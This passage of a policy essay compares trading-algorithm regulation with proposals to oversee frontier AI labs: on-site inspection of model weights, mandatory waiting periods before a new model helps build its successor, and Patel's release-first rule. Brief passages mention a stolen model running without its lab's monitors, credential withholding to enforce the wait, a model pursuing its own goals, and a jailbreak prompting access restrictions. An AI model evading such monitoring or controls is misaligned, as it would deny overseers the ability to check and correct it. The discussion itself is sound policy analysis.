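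In November 2016, the CFTC offered a compromise under which its staff would need either a subpoena or a "special call", a demand that the commissioners had to approve by vote. Opponents replied that a special call still lacked the protections of a subpoena. In 2020, the CFTC withdrew Regulation AT and adopted three broad principles for futures exchanges. These require exchanges to have rules against disruptions, apply pre-trade checks to electronic orders and report significant disruptions to the CFTC. They do not give the CFTC routine access to a firm's code.

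Labs could use the same arguments to keep regulators away from their model weights. They would be right to object to giving regulators copies, because a government archive of weights would be an extremely attractive target for thieves. Someone who steals a trading program can compete with its owner until markets change, but stealing a frontier model's weights lets the thief run the model without any of the lab's monitors.

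An inspector has little use for a copy of a model's weights. A programmer can read source code and find a broken counter like the one in Power Peg, but nobody can read billions of weights and see what a model will do. The inspector has to run the model, watch what it does and read the records of earlier sessions, all of which can happen on the lab's computers. Charnock, Williams and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in patent lawsuits, where experts read the other side's source code on a secured computer at its lawyers' offices. Every inspection is logged, and no copies leave the room.

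Losing the argument also mattered less for the CFTC than it would for an AI regulator, because the CFTC can still judge a trading program by the orders in the exchanges' records. An AI regulator that can't inspect a lab's systems has to rely on the lab's reports.

Research plans are harder to protect, because an inspector can remember a plan without copying it. The EU's MiFID II offers a possible compromise, since it lets regulators demand a description of a firm's trading strategies, along with its limits and main controls, without asking for the code. A lab could similarly tell a regulator that it plans to let agents choose which training experiments to run, and explain what limits the agents would have, without describing the experiments.

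### A pause before building the successor

The proposals so far would let outsiders see what a lab does but wouldn't slow it down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues for a law that would do both. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and limit how fast labs may use AI to build better AI. Under the main mechanism, which Lifland (2026) quotes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a lab that trains a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

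Amodei worries about full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor and humans neither take part nor understand the process. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait voluntarily. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its model weights and improve its alignment work. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A lab that waited 90 days alone could lose its whole lead, which is the main reason to impose the wait on every lab by law.

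A wait before using a new model sets research back by less than the length of the wait, because the lab keeps working with its previous model. Suppose the old model makes research 1.8 times as fast as people could manage without AI, and the new one makes it twice as fast. During a 60-day wait, the lab does 60 × 1.8 = 108 days' worth of unaided research instead of 60 × 2 = 120. With the new model, it can make up the missing 12 days' worth in six days. The wait sets research back more if the new model is a much bigger improvement, and each delay also postpones later models.

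Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that 60-day waits would delay superintelligence by about four months in total, and 14-day waits by 37 days. They used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the group Lifland writes for. Lifland similarly estimated that waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. The agreement isn't strong evidence, because both estimates rely on the same group's modelling. Lifland also generously assumed that the wait would apply to every small improvement. If it applied only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", a lab could avoid it by improving its models in many small steps.

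*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Amodei considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland would like a much longer slowdown but thinks even 14 days is useful practice.

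A waiting period could help outsiders more than these estimates suggest, because it would give them time to examine a model before the model can affect its successor. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic would have fit within a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one. A two-week wait would be long enough for quick tests like those in Anthropic's 24-hour check, and for some longer sessions.

Someone would also have to verify that the lab was waiting. It may be unclear whether fixing a bug in the training code counts as research aimed at improving capabilities. Under a clearer rule, the lab would give the new model no credentials for the training systems until the wait ended, much as a trading firm puts a share on its banned list. An embedded evaluator could then check the credentials instead of judging the purpose of every task.

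### Release it or don't build with it

The podcaster Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, supports the wait but would also bar a lab from using a model to build its successor until the public had had access to the model for at least 90 days. Millions of users would then find faults that a few evaluators might miss, and governments would see how capable the models had become.

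Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, 2026, shows how much the condition would add. If Anthropic had finished training it on September 23, the date of METR's observations, it could have started using it to build a successor on these dates:

| Rule | Earliest date |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day experiment | October 7, 2026 |
| Amodei's proposal, with a 60-day wait | November 22, 2026 |
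| Amodei's proposal, with a 90-day wait | December 22, 2026 |
| Patel's amendment | February 7, 2027 |

Patel expects labs to release less without such a rule. Preparing a model for the public takes safety filters, legal work and training in skills like designing slides, none of which helps the lab build the next model. As AI research speeds up, the lab will lose more progress by spending effort on a release. Patel also thinks labs may fear a political backlash if each release threatens more people's jobs.

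One objection is that some models are too dangerous to release. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it could find thousands of weaknesses in networks that experts had believed were highly secure. The US government later ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two newer models. According to thezvi's *AI #173*, the administration blamed a jailbreak, which is a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards.

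Patel replies that a lab that can't trust its safeguards with the public shouldn't trust the model to build its successor. On this view, the problems a lab must solve before release are among those it must solve before letting the model do AI research. This argument is persuasive about a model that might pursue its own goals, but less so about misuse. A lab can choose which staff use a model internally, but it can't choose which members of the public will try to make a weapon with it, so a model could be safe to use internally and still be dangerous to release.

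Patel would let labs take time to build safeguards before release, and suggests that the public version could refuse to do frontier AI research so that foreign competitors can't benefit. But users would then never see the model do the work that the rule is meant to make safer. The rule would also press the lab to hurry, because every extra day of safety testing before release would postpone the successor by a day. A government order blocking a release could halt the lab's research with that model.

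Trading law offers little support for compulsory release. No rule makes a trading firm sell its algorithm, even though an unsold algorithm can disrupt a market. The closest parallel is the ban on insider trading, which Everbright broke when it sold futures before announcing its error. Someone with important inside information must generally disclose it or refrain from trading on it, and Patel would similarly make labs release a model or refrain from building with it. But a firm that discovers a profitable pattern through its own research may keep it secret and trade on it, and a model a lab trains is more like that research than inside information.

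A lab could get part of the benefit by giving the model to several hundred vetted outside researchers for the 90 days, with permission to publish what they find. The researchers would notice less than millions of users would, but they could also test the model on AI research, and the lab wouldn't have to release a dangerous model to everyone.
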